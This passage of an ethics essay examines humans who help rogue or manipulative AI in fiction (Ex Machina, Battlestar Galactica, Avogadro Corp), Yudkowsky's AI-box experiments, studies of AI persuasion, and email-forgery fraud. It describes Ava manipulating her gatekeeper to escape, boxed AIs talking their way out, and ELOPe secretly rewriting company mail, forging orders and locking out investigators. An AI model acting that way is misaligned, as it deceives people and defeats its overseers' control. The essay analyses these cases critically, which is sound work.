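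The philosopher Ben Bramble has argued that a machine that erases enough of a person's past might replace that person with someone else. If he is right, Cypher is arranging his own death by having his memory erased, and the famous actor who wakes up to enjoy the reward will be someone else. The encyclopedia treats this worry as a refusal to accept the thought experiment's terms, but Cypher has no guarantee that he will survive the procedure.

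### The wish and its price

Nozick set up his thought experiment so that concern for other people would not be a reason to stay unplugged. Everyone else can plug in too, and in his 1989 version "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines, so nobody has to stay outside to help. In *The Matrix*, concern for others is a reason to refuse, because the beings who run the simulation have enslaved humanity and want something in return for a place in it.

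Many people who answer Nozick's question still think about others, even though he tells them not to. One of Weijers's students wrote of having "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a later study said, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". For a researcher studying well-being, such answers are mistakes because they ignore the rules, but they raise the obligations that Cypher fails to consider. None of these experiments asked anyone to hand over a friend in exchange for a place in the machine, so the finding that 55 percent would send Boris back is almost no evidence of how many people would do what Cypher does.

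If Cypher had only asked to return to the simulation and the machines had agreed, his crewmates could have called him a deserter and would have been one man short, but Dozer, Apoc and Switch would have been alive. People may reasonably disagree about whether life in the simulation is good and still agree that Cypher had no right to sacrifice other people's lives for it.

### Baltar's secret

Gaius Baltar, the scientist in *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), does his greatest damage unknowingly rather than through such a bargain. The Cylons are robots that rebelled against the humans who built them. After a forty-year armistice, they return with models that pass for human, including Number Six, who becomes Baltar's lover. He thinks she works for a defense contractor, and he lets her into the defense mainframe to give her an advantage in bidding and to keep her. She also helps him write a navigation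 program for the fleet and hides back doors in it. The Cylons use the back doors to disable the warships, then bomb the Twelve Colonies, killing billions of people while about 50,000 escape.

Baltar acts freely, since wanting to please a lover is not duress, and the attack might well have failed without him. It is harder to judge what he should have known. Nobody knew that Cylons could look human, so he could not have been expected to suspect it. But he knew he was giving military secrets to someone with no right to them, and he had good reason to wonder who else might see them.

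Lepora and Goodin's formula gives an odd result if the wrong is the genocide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack kills 20 billion people and that Baltar's carelessness makes his responsibility only one in a thousand. If his contribution counts in full, he scores the equivalent of 20 million deaths. Zion has about 250,000 inhabitants in the sequels, so Cypher could deliberately betray all of them and score far less. Few people would accept that ranking. It seems fairer to judge Baltar mainly by the wrong he could have foreseen, a leak to a company or a human spy, which carries the death penalty in the Colonies but is far less serious than genocide.

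Baltar then hides what he did, even though Number Six has told him the truth and he can no longer plead ignorance. He escapes because an officer, Karl Agathon, gives up a seat for him, and he becomes a scientific adviser to the new president, Laura Roslin. When he recognizes a Cylon device in the command center of the warship *Galactica*, he can't explain how he knows what it is without giving himself away. He therefore accuses a civilian, Aaron Doral, citing a Cylon test he has made up, and the crew abandon Doral on a remote station. By luck, Doral turns out to be a Cylon, but Baltar would have done the same to an innocent man.

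Fear of punishment explains Baltar's silence but does not excuse it. An ordinary suspect may not have to confess, but Baltar has accepted the job of finding Cylons and is hiding what he knows about how they work. It is harder to say how much his silence helps the Cylons, because the crew soon learn from another source that Cylons can look human. He had helped them a great deal through the mainframe, though he knew little at the time.

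Worse, the secrecy also leaves him free to give a nuclear warhead to Gina, a copy of Number Six who is hiding among a group of pacifists. He knows she is a Cylon. She uses the warhead to destroy a passenger liner. By the count in Battlestar Wiki's *Crossroads, Part I*, the fleet loses about 5,500 people before the occupation, most of them in that explosion. Baltar may not have known her plans, but he had good reason to expect that she would use the warhead to do harm.

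### The death list

Baltar meanwhile wins the presidency by promising to settle a newly found planet, New Caprica. A year later the Cylons arrive, having detected the warhead's explosion from a light-year away. Baltar surrenders and stays on as a figurehead. The threat to him here is real, though he helped cause it by giving away the warhead. His surrender is easy to defend, because the remaining warships have fled and the settlers cannot fight off a fleet.

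The death list is a harder case. The Cylons demand that Baltar sign an order to execute about 200 prisoners. According to a viewer who rewatched the scene for the forum thread *Battlestar Galactica 4.6*, a Cylon of the Doral model shoots a Number Six who objects, then holds a gun to Baltar's head. Baltar says he can't and won't sign. Then a vision of Six that only he can see tells him he must, and when he looks down, his name is on the paper.

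Others in the thread disagree about whether Baltar should have refused to sign. One thinks signing saved his life, since the Cylons would have shot him and then the prisoners. Another replies that people have died on principle rather than sign such an order. Both could be right, because Baltar can be excused for signing even if a hero would have refused. The Cylons want his signature so that a human president shares the responsibility, but they have the guns and could kill the prisoners without it. The resistance rescues the prisoners before the firing squad shoots.

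| Act | What he knows | How free he is | What the act adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the mainframe | That he is breaking the law, but not for whom | Free | Probably essential | Guilty of a serious leak, much less of genocide |
| Hides it | Everything | Free, though afraid of execution | Hard to show | Complicit to a lesser degree |
| Gives Gina the warhead | That she is a Cylon | Free | Essential | Gravely complicit |
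| Surrenders | Everything | The whole settlement is under threat | Little, since the Cylons have already won | Justified |
| Signs the death list | Everything | There is a gun to his head | Little | Excused, though not admirable |

### The police and the secret tribunal

Ordinary settlers also work for the Cylons on New Caprica. Battlestar Wiki's *New Caprica Police* describes a masked force of perhaps 200 people, some of whom the Cylons coerced. Others volunteered because they thought human police would treat people better than the Centurions, the Cylons' armed robots. But they went on to round people up, beat them and kill some. The resistance sent a suicide bomber to kill Baltar at a police graduation, but Baltar stayed away and the bomber killed 33 cadets.

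James Lyman, known as Jammer, shows how a decent man might join the police. In the web series *The Resistance*, he hears Colonel Saul Tigh plan an attack near a hospital and say that the people inside will "just have to take their chances." He also sees the police as a way to get Centurions off the streets, according to the Battlestar Galactica Wiki. That is a reasonable argument for patrolling a market, but a poor one for the deadly raids he later takes part in. He also helps escort the 200 prisoners to their execution, though he secretly frees one of them, Cally Tyrol.

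After the settlers escape, six former resistance members meet in secret to judge people like Jammer. The interim president, Tom Zarek, has authorized this tribunal, called the Circle. In the episode "Collaborators", its members convict Jammer and throw him out of a launch tube into space, although he tells one of them, Galen Tyrol, that he saved Tyrol's wife. According to Battlestar Wiki's *The Circle*, Tyrol wants clear evidence, while another member, Charlie Connor, wants revenge for his dead son.

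They next condemn Felix Gaeta, Baltar's aide, mostly because he worked in Baltar's office. He refuses to beg for his life. When Kara Thrace taunts him about his claim that he used an overturned dog dish to signal the resistance, Tyrol realizes that Gaeta was the secret source who had been feeding the resistance information. Battlestar Wiki's *Collaborators* reports that Gaeta died in an early draft of the script. The broadcast version still makes a strong case against secret trials, because the same evidence would have come out at once if anybody had let Gaeta defend himself properly. Slant Magazine's *Battlestar Galactica Recap* calls the tribunal a jury "more interested in revenge than justice."

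Zarek's defense is that public trials would have divided the fleet for months and left Roslin to sign one death warrant after another. Roslin, now president again, rejects both public trials and the Circle's tribunal. She pardons everyone in the fleet and sets up a truth and reconciliation commission, so 56 other suspects on the Circle's list are never tried. The review *Recovery (Collaborators Reviewed)* (2006) finds this ending too neat to be realistic. But it does fit the problem, since the tribunal nearly killed one of the resistance's most useful members.

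### Baltar's trial and the argument from selective forgiveness

Baltar leaves New Caprica on a Cylon ship, and Roslin puts him on trial after the fleet recaptures him. The prosecutor charges him only for his conduct during the occupation, which is all she thinks she can prove. Gaeta falsely testifies that Baltar signed the death list without resisting. The defense lawyer, Romo Lampkin, argues that the surrender saved lives and that Roslin would have led the settlers into a hopeless fight.

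In "Crossroads, Part II", Lampkin calls a member of his own team, Lee Adama, as a witness. Lee is a former officer and the son of Admiral William Adama, one of the five judges. IMDb's *Crossroads* reproduces his speech, which makes roughly this argument:

1. Baltar faced an impossible situation, because the Cylons would probably have destroyed the settlement if he had refused to surrender.
2. Hundreds of others cooperated with the Cylons, and Roslin pardoned them all.
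3. The fleet has also forgiven terrible acts by its own officers. Tigh used suicide bombers, the admiral led a coup, and Lee himself shot down a civilian ship with over a thousand people aboard.
4. If the fleet can forgive all these people, it needs a good reason to treat Baltar differently.
5. It has no such reason. People dislike him, and they are ashamed of what they did on New Caprica, so they want to put the guilt on one man.

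Roslin might answer that no one is owed mercy, so forgiving one person does not oblige her to forgive the next. This works for private forgiveness, but a government that pardons "every human being in this Fleet" ought to explain why it leaves out Baltar. The government could point out that he was aboard a Cylon ship when Roslin spoke, but that is a technicality unrelated to what he deserves.

The officers' acts differ from Baltar's. Lee shot down the ship because he believed it endangered the fleet, and Tigh's bombers were attacking the occupation. Those aims may not justify the acts, but they weaken the comparison. The comparison with the police is stronger, since some of them joined freely and killed people, and Roslin pardoned them anyway. It would be hard to forgive those men and then execute Baltar for signing a paper at gunpoint.

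Roslin's best answer is that the fleet does not know what it would be forgiving. Lee lists his own crimes in open court, but Baltar has not told the court about the mainframe or the warhead. The prosecutor leaves out the attack on the Colonies for lack of evidence, and the writers dropped a subplot that would have brought it into the trial. Lee's argument succeeds on the charges before the court but cannot clear Baltar of the acts he is most to blame for.

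The judges acquit Baltar by three votes to two. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Crossroads, Part II*, Admiral Adama votes for acquittal because the prosecution has failed to prove its case, and he reminds Roslin that "not guilty" does not mean innocent. In the next season, when Baltar is badly wounded and Roslin has given him a painkiller, he finally tells her about the attack. She starts to let him bleed to death, then changes her mind and saves him.

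### When the rogue AI is a society

Unlike Colossus, the Cylons can disagree with one another. The twelve humanoid models, most of which have many copies, settle some questions by voting. When Baltar arrives on their ship after the occupation, three models want to keep him, three want him gone, and the Sixes cannot decide. The Number Six who objected to the death list died for taking his side against another Cylon.

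These divisions give a collaborator more room to do good. Baltar spends much of the occupation trying to persuade the Cylons to leave, and he has some chance of finding allies among them. Jammer's hope of softening the occupation from within is less foolish than it would be under a single machine. But the same hope can become an excuse for staying too long, and Baltar remains president even after the executions begin.

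It is also less clear that the Cylons are still rogue. Humans built the first of them, but after a rebellion and forty years of armistice they live as a separate people, and their makers' right to control them is hard to defend. By the time of New Caprica, helping them looks more like helping a foreign army than an escaped machine. An army, perhaps unlike a machine, can share the guilt for what its helpers do. It can also split or make peace, as when a group of Cylons later breaks with the rest and joins the fleet. Gaeta, whom the Circle nearly killed as a collaborator, leads a mutiny against that alliance.

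## Manipulation of a sympathetic helper in Ex Machina

Caleb Smith, the young programmer in *Ex Machina* (2014), helps a machine largely because he thinks helping it is right. Nobody threatens him as Colossus threatens Forbin, and unlike Baltar, he knows from the start that the woman who attracts him is a robot. Alex Garland wrote and directed the film, with advice from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan.

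### How Caleb comes to open the doors

Caleb works for Blue Book, a search-engine company, and wins a staff lottery for a week at the remote home of its chief executive, Nathan Bateman. Nathan asks him to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, is conscious. When Caleb works out that the lottery was a cover story, Nathan falsely claims to have picked him as the company's most talented coder. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* reproduces the dialogue in which Nathan finally admits that he chose Caleb based on his searches, which showed "a good kid" with a moral compass, no family and no girlfriend. Caleb asks whether Nathan also based Ava's face on Caleb's pornography profile, and Nathan does not deny it.

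In the second of their sessions, Ava objects that Caleb studies her but tells her nothing about himself, so he tells her about the car crash that killed his parents. The power then fails, cutting off Nathan's cameras, and she warns Caleb not to trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she switches to a harmless remark about books. Caleb first helps her by lying to Nathan afterwards, saying that nothing happened during the power cut.

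In the third session, Ava puts on clothes she would wear on a date and tells Caleb that his face shows he is attracted to her. In the fourth, she reveals that she causes the power cuts. In the fifth, she asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and whether anyone might switch him off. During the next power cut, she asks whether he wants to be with her.

Caleb learns the most important facts from sources other than Ava. Nathan tells him that a new model will replace her and that her memories will be erased. Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier robots, one of whom keeps asking why Nathan won't let her out. Kyoko, the silent servant, peels back her skin to show Caleb that she is a robot too. While Nathan is unconscious, Caleb also changes the security program so that a power cut will open the doors instead of locking them.

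When Ava begs Caleb for help the next day, he has already changed the program, so her plea cannot be what made him do it. He doesn't tell her about the change because he suspects that Nathan is watching. Nathan is watching through a battery-powered camera, and he tells Caleb that Ava was only pretending to like him and that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape.

That night Ava cuts the power and the doors open. Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious and fights Ava. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back, and Ava kills him. She asks Caleb to stay where he is, covers her body with skin from the older robots, and leaves in the helicopter meant for him. Caleb is locked in the house, and the film ends without showing whether anyone finds him.

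### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A persuader offers reasons, while a coercer changes the options, as Colossus does by making a missile strike the consequence of refusal. A manipulator leaves the target's options alone and, in Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Manipulators can do this by lying, but also with true statements, for example by making someone feel more guilt than the facts deserve.

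There is less agreement about what makes an influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Others define manipulation as trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not peer pressure. A third group points to pressure too weak to count as coercion, such as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most in this group claim only that some manipulation works this way.

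None of these accounts covers every case, so the broad sense of manipulation as exploiting or bypassing a person's judgment remains more useful here. Caleb's judgment is exploited more than bypassed. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need their targets to keep responding to reasons, because they use that ability for their own ends. This would explain why Nathan wanted someone with a moral compass, since a man without one might have watched the recordings and done nothing.

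### Which of Ava's acts qualify

| Ava's act | What is true in it | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns Caleb that Nathan lies | Nathan has lied about the lottery | No |
| Asks what will happen if she fails | Nathan plans to erase her memories | Probably not |
| Dresses for a date and asks if he is attracted to her | He is | Yes, if she is only using his attraction |
| Says she wants to be with him | Unknown, but she later abandons him | Probably, by trickery |
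| Begs for help | She is a captive and faces erasure | No, and he has already acted |
| Asks him to stay in the house | Nothing, if he takes it to mean she will return | Probably, by trickery |

Ava's question about failing the test is hard to classify because it is both honest and likely to upset Caleb. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. On this account, Ava's question is not manipulative, because the threat of erasure is a good reason to help her. Michael Klenk holds that people manipulate when they do not care whether their method reveals real reasons to the target. On his account, Ava manipulates Caleb if she would have asked the same question had there been no threat. Mills's account seems better here, because a prisoner who truthfully raises the danger to her life gives her visitor an excellent reason to act, whatever else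 she hopes to gain.

The flirting is different because Caleb would have as much reason to free Ava if she disliked him. Renzo's account still covers it, because it includes getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The film leaves it unclear which reason moved Caleb, since he is horrified by the recordings but also plans to leave with Ava.

Even if Ava did manipulate Caleb, she may have been justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which few philosophers would condemn. It also cites Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that manipulation can be a normal response to imprisonment. Ava has no lawyer, no telephone and nobody else to ask for help. If she is a person, pretending to love Caleb to survive is a small wrong at most. But her captivity does not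 excuse leaving him locked in, because by then Nathan is dead and she is free to leave.

Nathan also manipulates Caleb, with a much weaker excuse than Ava's. Like her, he wants Caleb to attempt a rescue, but he doesn't want it to succeed. He assures Caleb that Ava's affection is real, then says the opposite when the test is over. He also tears up her drawing where Caleb can see it on a monitor, partly to give Ava proof of his cruelty and partly to distract them both while he installs the hidden camera.

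### Dupe or rescuer

In one reading of the film, Caleb is a dupe who releases a dangerous machine. Ava studies him, tells him what he wants to hear, kills the one man who might contain her and discards Caleb when he is no longer useful. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction comes close to this reading when it describes the ending, with Ava in control and Caleb trapped like "a butterfly in a bell jar." This reading assumes that her affection was false and that she will treat other people as she treated him. She could still have feelings, since a conscious being can be ruthless.

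The other reading is that Caleb is right to help a prisoner, who then wrongs him. Nathan has locked up a thinking being and plans to erase her memory because he has a better design. Scientific American's introduction to an interview with Garland calls Ava sentient and suggests she knows what failing the test would mean. This reading assumes that she has experiences and interests of her own, so imprisonment and erasure harm her. On this view, she deserves rescue even if she is unkind and does not love Caleb.

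Ava's success with Caleb shows that she can predict him well, but not that she feels anything. Nathan thinks it proves she is a true AI, because she had to use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy to escape. Caleb had already given the best reply on his second day, when he pointed out that a chess computer's good moves do not show that it knows it is playing chess.

The evidence that Ava has wishes is slightly better. She tells Caleb that she would like to visit a busy traffic intersection and watch people, and she goes to one after her escape. By then she has nobody left to persuade, so she probably did not invent the wish to influence him, but a machine without feelings could pursue a goal in the same way.

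If Ava has no mind, it is debatable whether she manipulates anyone. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent, and Sven Nyholm would say that a machine without intent exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. Caleb would be just as mistaken about her whether or not that influence counts as manipulation. But he would have rescued nobody, and only the people she might harm would matter morally.

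Ava may be both a person with a right to leave Nathan's house and a danger to anyone who gets in her way. This combined reading arguably fits the ending best, and it makes Caleb's decision harder than either reading alone.

### Caleb's share of the blame

Caleb's strongest excuse for secrecy is that he had nobody safe to tell. Nathan was Ava's jailer and would have stopped him. Caleb could not use the telephone, he had signed an agreement that let Nathan audit his data without limit, and the helicopter was not due until the end of the week. He could have gone home and reported what he had seen, but Ava might have lost her memory by then.

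Caleb is more to blame for trusting his own judgment. He had asked Nathan whether Ava's sexuality was there to distract him, like a magician's attractive assistant, and he knew she could read his face well enough to catch him lying. These were good reasons to doubt his judgment of her, but he mostly suspected Nathan. He also had no plan in case he was wrong. His change opened the doors for Ava before he had any way to stop her or even make sure he could leave.

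Other people would bear the risk if Caleb was wrong about Ava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is a person whom Nathan will in effect kill. Freeing her would then save half a life on average. If he also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she will kill a hundred people, freeing her would cause one death on average. A defender could reply that it is wrong to imprison people for what they might do, and that is true if they have done nothing. But Caleb was deciding for everyone outside the house after knowing her for less than a week.

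Caleb could not know what Ava would do, so her later conduct does not by itself prove that he decided badly. She leaves him in much the position he had proposed to her for Nathan, who would wake up locked inside after Caleb and Ava walked out.

Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, Caleb's contribution is large, and he acts freely. If Ava is a wronged prisoner, her escape is not a wrong, so he is at most reckless about what followed. If she is a dangerous machine, he is complicit to the extent that he ignored the warning signs. In either case, he is not an accomplice to Nathan's murder in the ordinary sense, because he meant to lock Nathan in, not to kill him.

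### The AI-box experiments

Twelve years before the film, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, tried to show that a person could talk someone into a release like this. People had told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless inside a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. He replied that it would persuade them to let it out. He played the AI in private online chats, with Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He would pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in.

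The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later games:

- The AI player may use any argument, including lies, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may drop out of character or simply go on refusing.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works.
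- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games, some for up to $5,000, and won one and lost two, according to the critical wiki article *AI-box experiment*. Other people have since played with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat.

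Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by saying that anyone who read the winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them. That is probably true, but the secrecy also hides why he won. He might have argued that a victory would draw attention to the dangers of AI, a possible tactic listed in the wiki article. That argument could persuade a gatekeeper who already shared his worries, but it would be useless to a real AI. According to the article, he won against followers and lost to outsiders. That would fit this explanation, though nobody can check it without the transcripts.

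Five games would be weak evidence even if transcripts were available. Three wins in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and the players were volunteers. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* adds that prison guards seldom free prisoners who are cleverer than they are. But a guard who frees a prisoner can lose a job, while a gatekeeper who released the AI in the first two games gave up $10 or $20. The games do show that some people who resolve to refuse can change their minds within an evening.

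Ava has advantages that Yudkowsky did not: several days, a face that Nathan may have designed for Caleb, and facts that Caleb can check for himself. The protocol also assumes that the gatekeeper has the right to release the AI, while Caleb has only the ability. He is more like the night janitor with a cellphone whom, Yudkowsky suggests, a real AI might persuade if security were lax.

### Whether tailoring made the difference

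Nathan's use of Caleb's searches suggests that an AI becomes much more persuasive when it knows about its listener. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested a modest version of this idea by having 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

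When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would move toward its side were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than the human's, a difference that could have been chance. Humans who received the facts did no better than humans who did not.

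The original article also reported that the facts significantly improved GPT-4's own performance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated improvement is 48.7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 percent to a rise of 127.6 percent. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can beat a human debater when it has the facts, but not that the facts made it win.

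A much larger experiment found that tailoring helps only a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Without tailoring, the models moved people by about 8.5 points. Several changes increased the effect:

| Change | Extra points |
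|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether personalization makes appeals more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that personality or moral values may be more useful to a persuader than demographic facts. That would favor Nathan, who had Caleb's entire search history. AI can also be very persuasive without personal information. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based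 dialogue* (2026), it was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers.

An AI's knowledge of a person may affect how they see the machine more than what they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an AI with access to past chats seemed to users more like a friend and more likely to be conscious. Caleb has to judge whether Ava is conscious, so her attention to him could distort his verdict even if it never changed his mind about an argument. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that emotional language in conversations about charity altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

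None of these experiments comes close to asking someone to release a captive, and they also leave out Nathan's most powerful method, which was to choose the person Ava would try to persuade. Researchers assign people to conditions at random so that they can measure the effect of the message. If, hypothetically, one Blue Book employee in a hundred would free Ava, a real lottery would almost always bring her someone who refused. Nathan could search for that one employee, so Ava only had to persuade a man who was already likely to help her.

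## Employees who obey forged messages in Avogadro Corp

Unlike Caleb, the office workers in Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* don't know they are helping a machine, because its instructions look like ordinary e-mail from their managers and colleagues.

### How ELOPe gets what it needs

Avogadro is an internet company much like Google. David Ryan, one of its senior developers, works on ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which suggests wording to make a message more persuasive. The program tailors its suggestions to the recipient by studying their past exchanges with other people. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), the suggestions work even on project members who know that the program has improved the text.

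The analysis uses so much computing power that the head of Communication Products threatens to throw the project off his servers. Ryan can't speed up the program, ELOPe, in time, so he stays up all night giving it a hidden directive to read all of Avogadro's internal mail and silently alter it to protect the project. The project soon has 5,000 servers from other divisions. The staff who reassign them presumably believe that management has approved the transfer.

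ELOPe then sends out orders for major upgrades to the barges that house the company's offshore data centers. The upgrades make no obvious sense, but few people in a company that size expect to understand every order, and those doing the work probably assume that someone senior has a reason. ELOPe also locks people who look too closely at the project out of their accounts, or sends them on pointless errands. Someone who can't log in will usually blame a technical fault. According to Hertling's synopsis of *Avogadro Corp*, the program also redirects company money, reassigns staff and arms itself.

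ELOPe is a rogue AI even though Ryan set its goal, because Avogadro's management, not Ryan, has the right to decide what the program does. Whether ELOPe has a mind is less clear. *Avogadro Corp. (2011)* (2024), a review of the novel, calls it sentient, while Fourmilab leaves the question open. The plot doesn't depend on the answer, since the employees respond only to the messages.

### Forged authority and the innocent agent

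Forged authority means instructions that falsely appear to come from someone entitled to give them. Unlike what Ava does to Caleb, it hardly depends on the target's feelings. An employee who moves servers on a manager's apparent orders is reasoning well from a false belief about who sent the message.

ELOPe can forge authority by inventing a message or changing a real one. A changed message is harder to catch. If the recipient asks the manager, "Did you e-mail me about the servers?", the manager will truthfully say yes, and the two of them will discover the forgery only if they compare the wording.

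In law, an innocent agent is someone who doesn't know that another person is using them to commit an offense. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum for her baby, saying it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as the murderer, just as if she had given the poison herself. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for anyone who causes an innocent person to carry out an offense and has the guilty state of mind that the offense requires.

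Under the doctrine of innocent agency, guilt falls on the person who used the agent rather than on the agent, but the sender here is a program that no court could convict. Ryan can be treated as the guilty principal when employees give up servers. He wanted his colleagues to do so because of doctored mail, so he is arguably guilty of defrauding his employer even though he wrote none of the messages. But he did not want ELOPe to arm itself, and he was at most reckless about what else it might do. Employees who help with the weapons may therefore be innocent agents without a guilty principal.

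### When obedience becomes negligence

An employee who never questions a suspicious order is partly to blame, as is the courier who ignores plain warning signs. Learned Hand, the judge who held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, also proposed a test for negligence in 1947. Under this test, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it might prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Courts use the test to decide who should pay for accidents, and criminal negligence requires a worse failure, but the test is a useful guide to when an employee should check an order.

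Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 servers are worth $10 million and one such request in 10,000 is forged. The expected loss is $1,000, and a phone call to check costs a few dollars, so the employee should call. If the message asked for a $20 cable instead, the expected loss would be a fifth of a cent, and checking would be a waste of time.

| Person | What they probably believe | What should make them ask | Verdict |
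|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who move the servers | Management has approved it | The size of the transfer | Slightly negligent if they never check |
| Workers who upgrade the barges | Someone senior has a reason | The work makes no obvious sense | Blameless if only their bosses could question it |
| Whoever supplies the weapons | The company has a lawful use for them | An internet company is arming itself | Seriously negligent |
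| Ryan's teammates | They have finally won management over | Managers were about to shut them down | Negligent, though pleased |
| Ryan | His directive is working | He wrote the directive | Complicit in the fraud |

Hertling describes Ryan and his team as thrilled when the extra servers and programmers arrive. People usually look harder for a mistake in a bill than in a refund, so a machine is less likely to be questioned if it sends good news. The team's pleasure makes their failure to question the news easy to understand but does not excuse it, because they knew better than anyone how unlikely they were to get these resources.

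An employee who suspected a message was forged would have to check it by phone or in person, because ELOPe could read and answer any reply sent through the mail system.

### Real employees and faked instructions

Criminals use the same trick in business email compromise. They break into or imitate a trusted email account and use it to send instructions, usually for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025. Losses totaled about $3.05 billion, second only to investment fraud, and averaged roughly $123,000 per complaint.

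| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

One of the FBI's 2025 cases includes a real innocent agent. In March, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received wiring instructions that seemed to come from a title company and sent more than $1.3 million to a stranger's account. The stranger, also a fraud victim, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account after a clerk failed to spot a forgery. By then the receiving bank knew about the first fraud, so it asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the money.

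Little of this seems to need advanced AI. Fortra's *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports* says businesses linked just over $30 million in 2025 losses to AI, about 1 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell who or what wrote a message.

The best-known case involving AI cost Arup, a British engineering and design firm, HK$200 million ($25.6 million, according to Fortune, 2024) in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, according to Dezeen. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week.

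Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a synthetic recording of a real person. The criminals had made the deepfakes from video and audio of the real executives on YouTube. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes a police superintendent as saying that the videos were pre-recorded and that the victim had no dialogue with the fake participants. The victim discovered the fraud only when he raised the payments with headquarters.

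The Arup employee doubted the message but then trusted a verification that the criminals had arranged. This is the same mistake as asking ELOPe by e-mail whether an e-mail is genuine. The request for secrecy was another warning sign, because it gave him a reason not to mention the payments to anyone who could have stopped them.

These cases make the first half of Hertling's premise very believable, because they show that staff do carry out large, unusual orders forged in someone else's name. ELOPe also has an advantage over most criminals, because it has read the company's mail and knows who normally asks whom for what. This knowledge may help it more than tailored prose, which added little to persuasion in the experiments on political arguments. But the FBI's figures include only frauds that victims reported, not the forged messages that staff deleted, so they do not show how often a typical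 employee would obey.

### Would employees obey an AI openly?

ELOPe might not need to send messages under human names if people obeyed software just as readily. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, that compared how far people would follow unethical instructions from a human supervisor and from an AI one. People consistently followed the AI less.

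The first experiment suggested that people resist an AI supervisor more because they see less of a mind in it. The next two varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have, first between two AIs and then between two humans. The fourth offered participants money so that their choice had real consequences, and they again resisted the AI more. The size of the gap depended partly on participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent.

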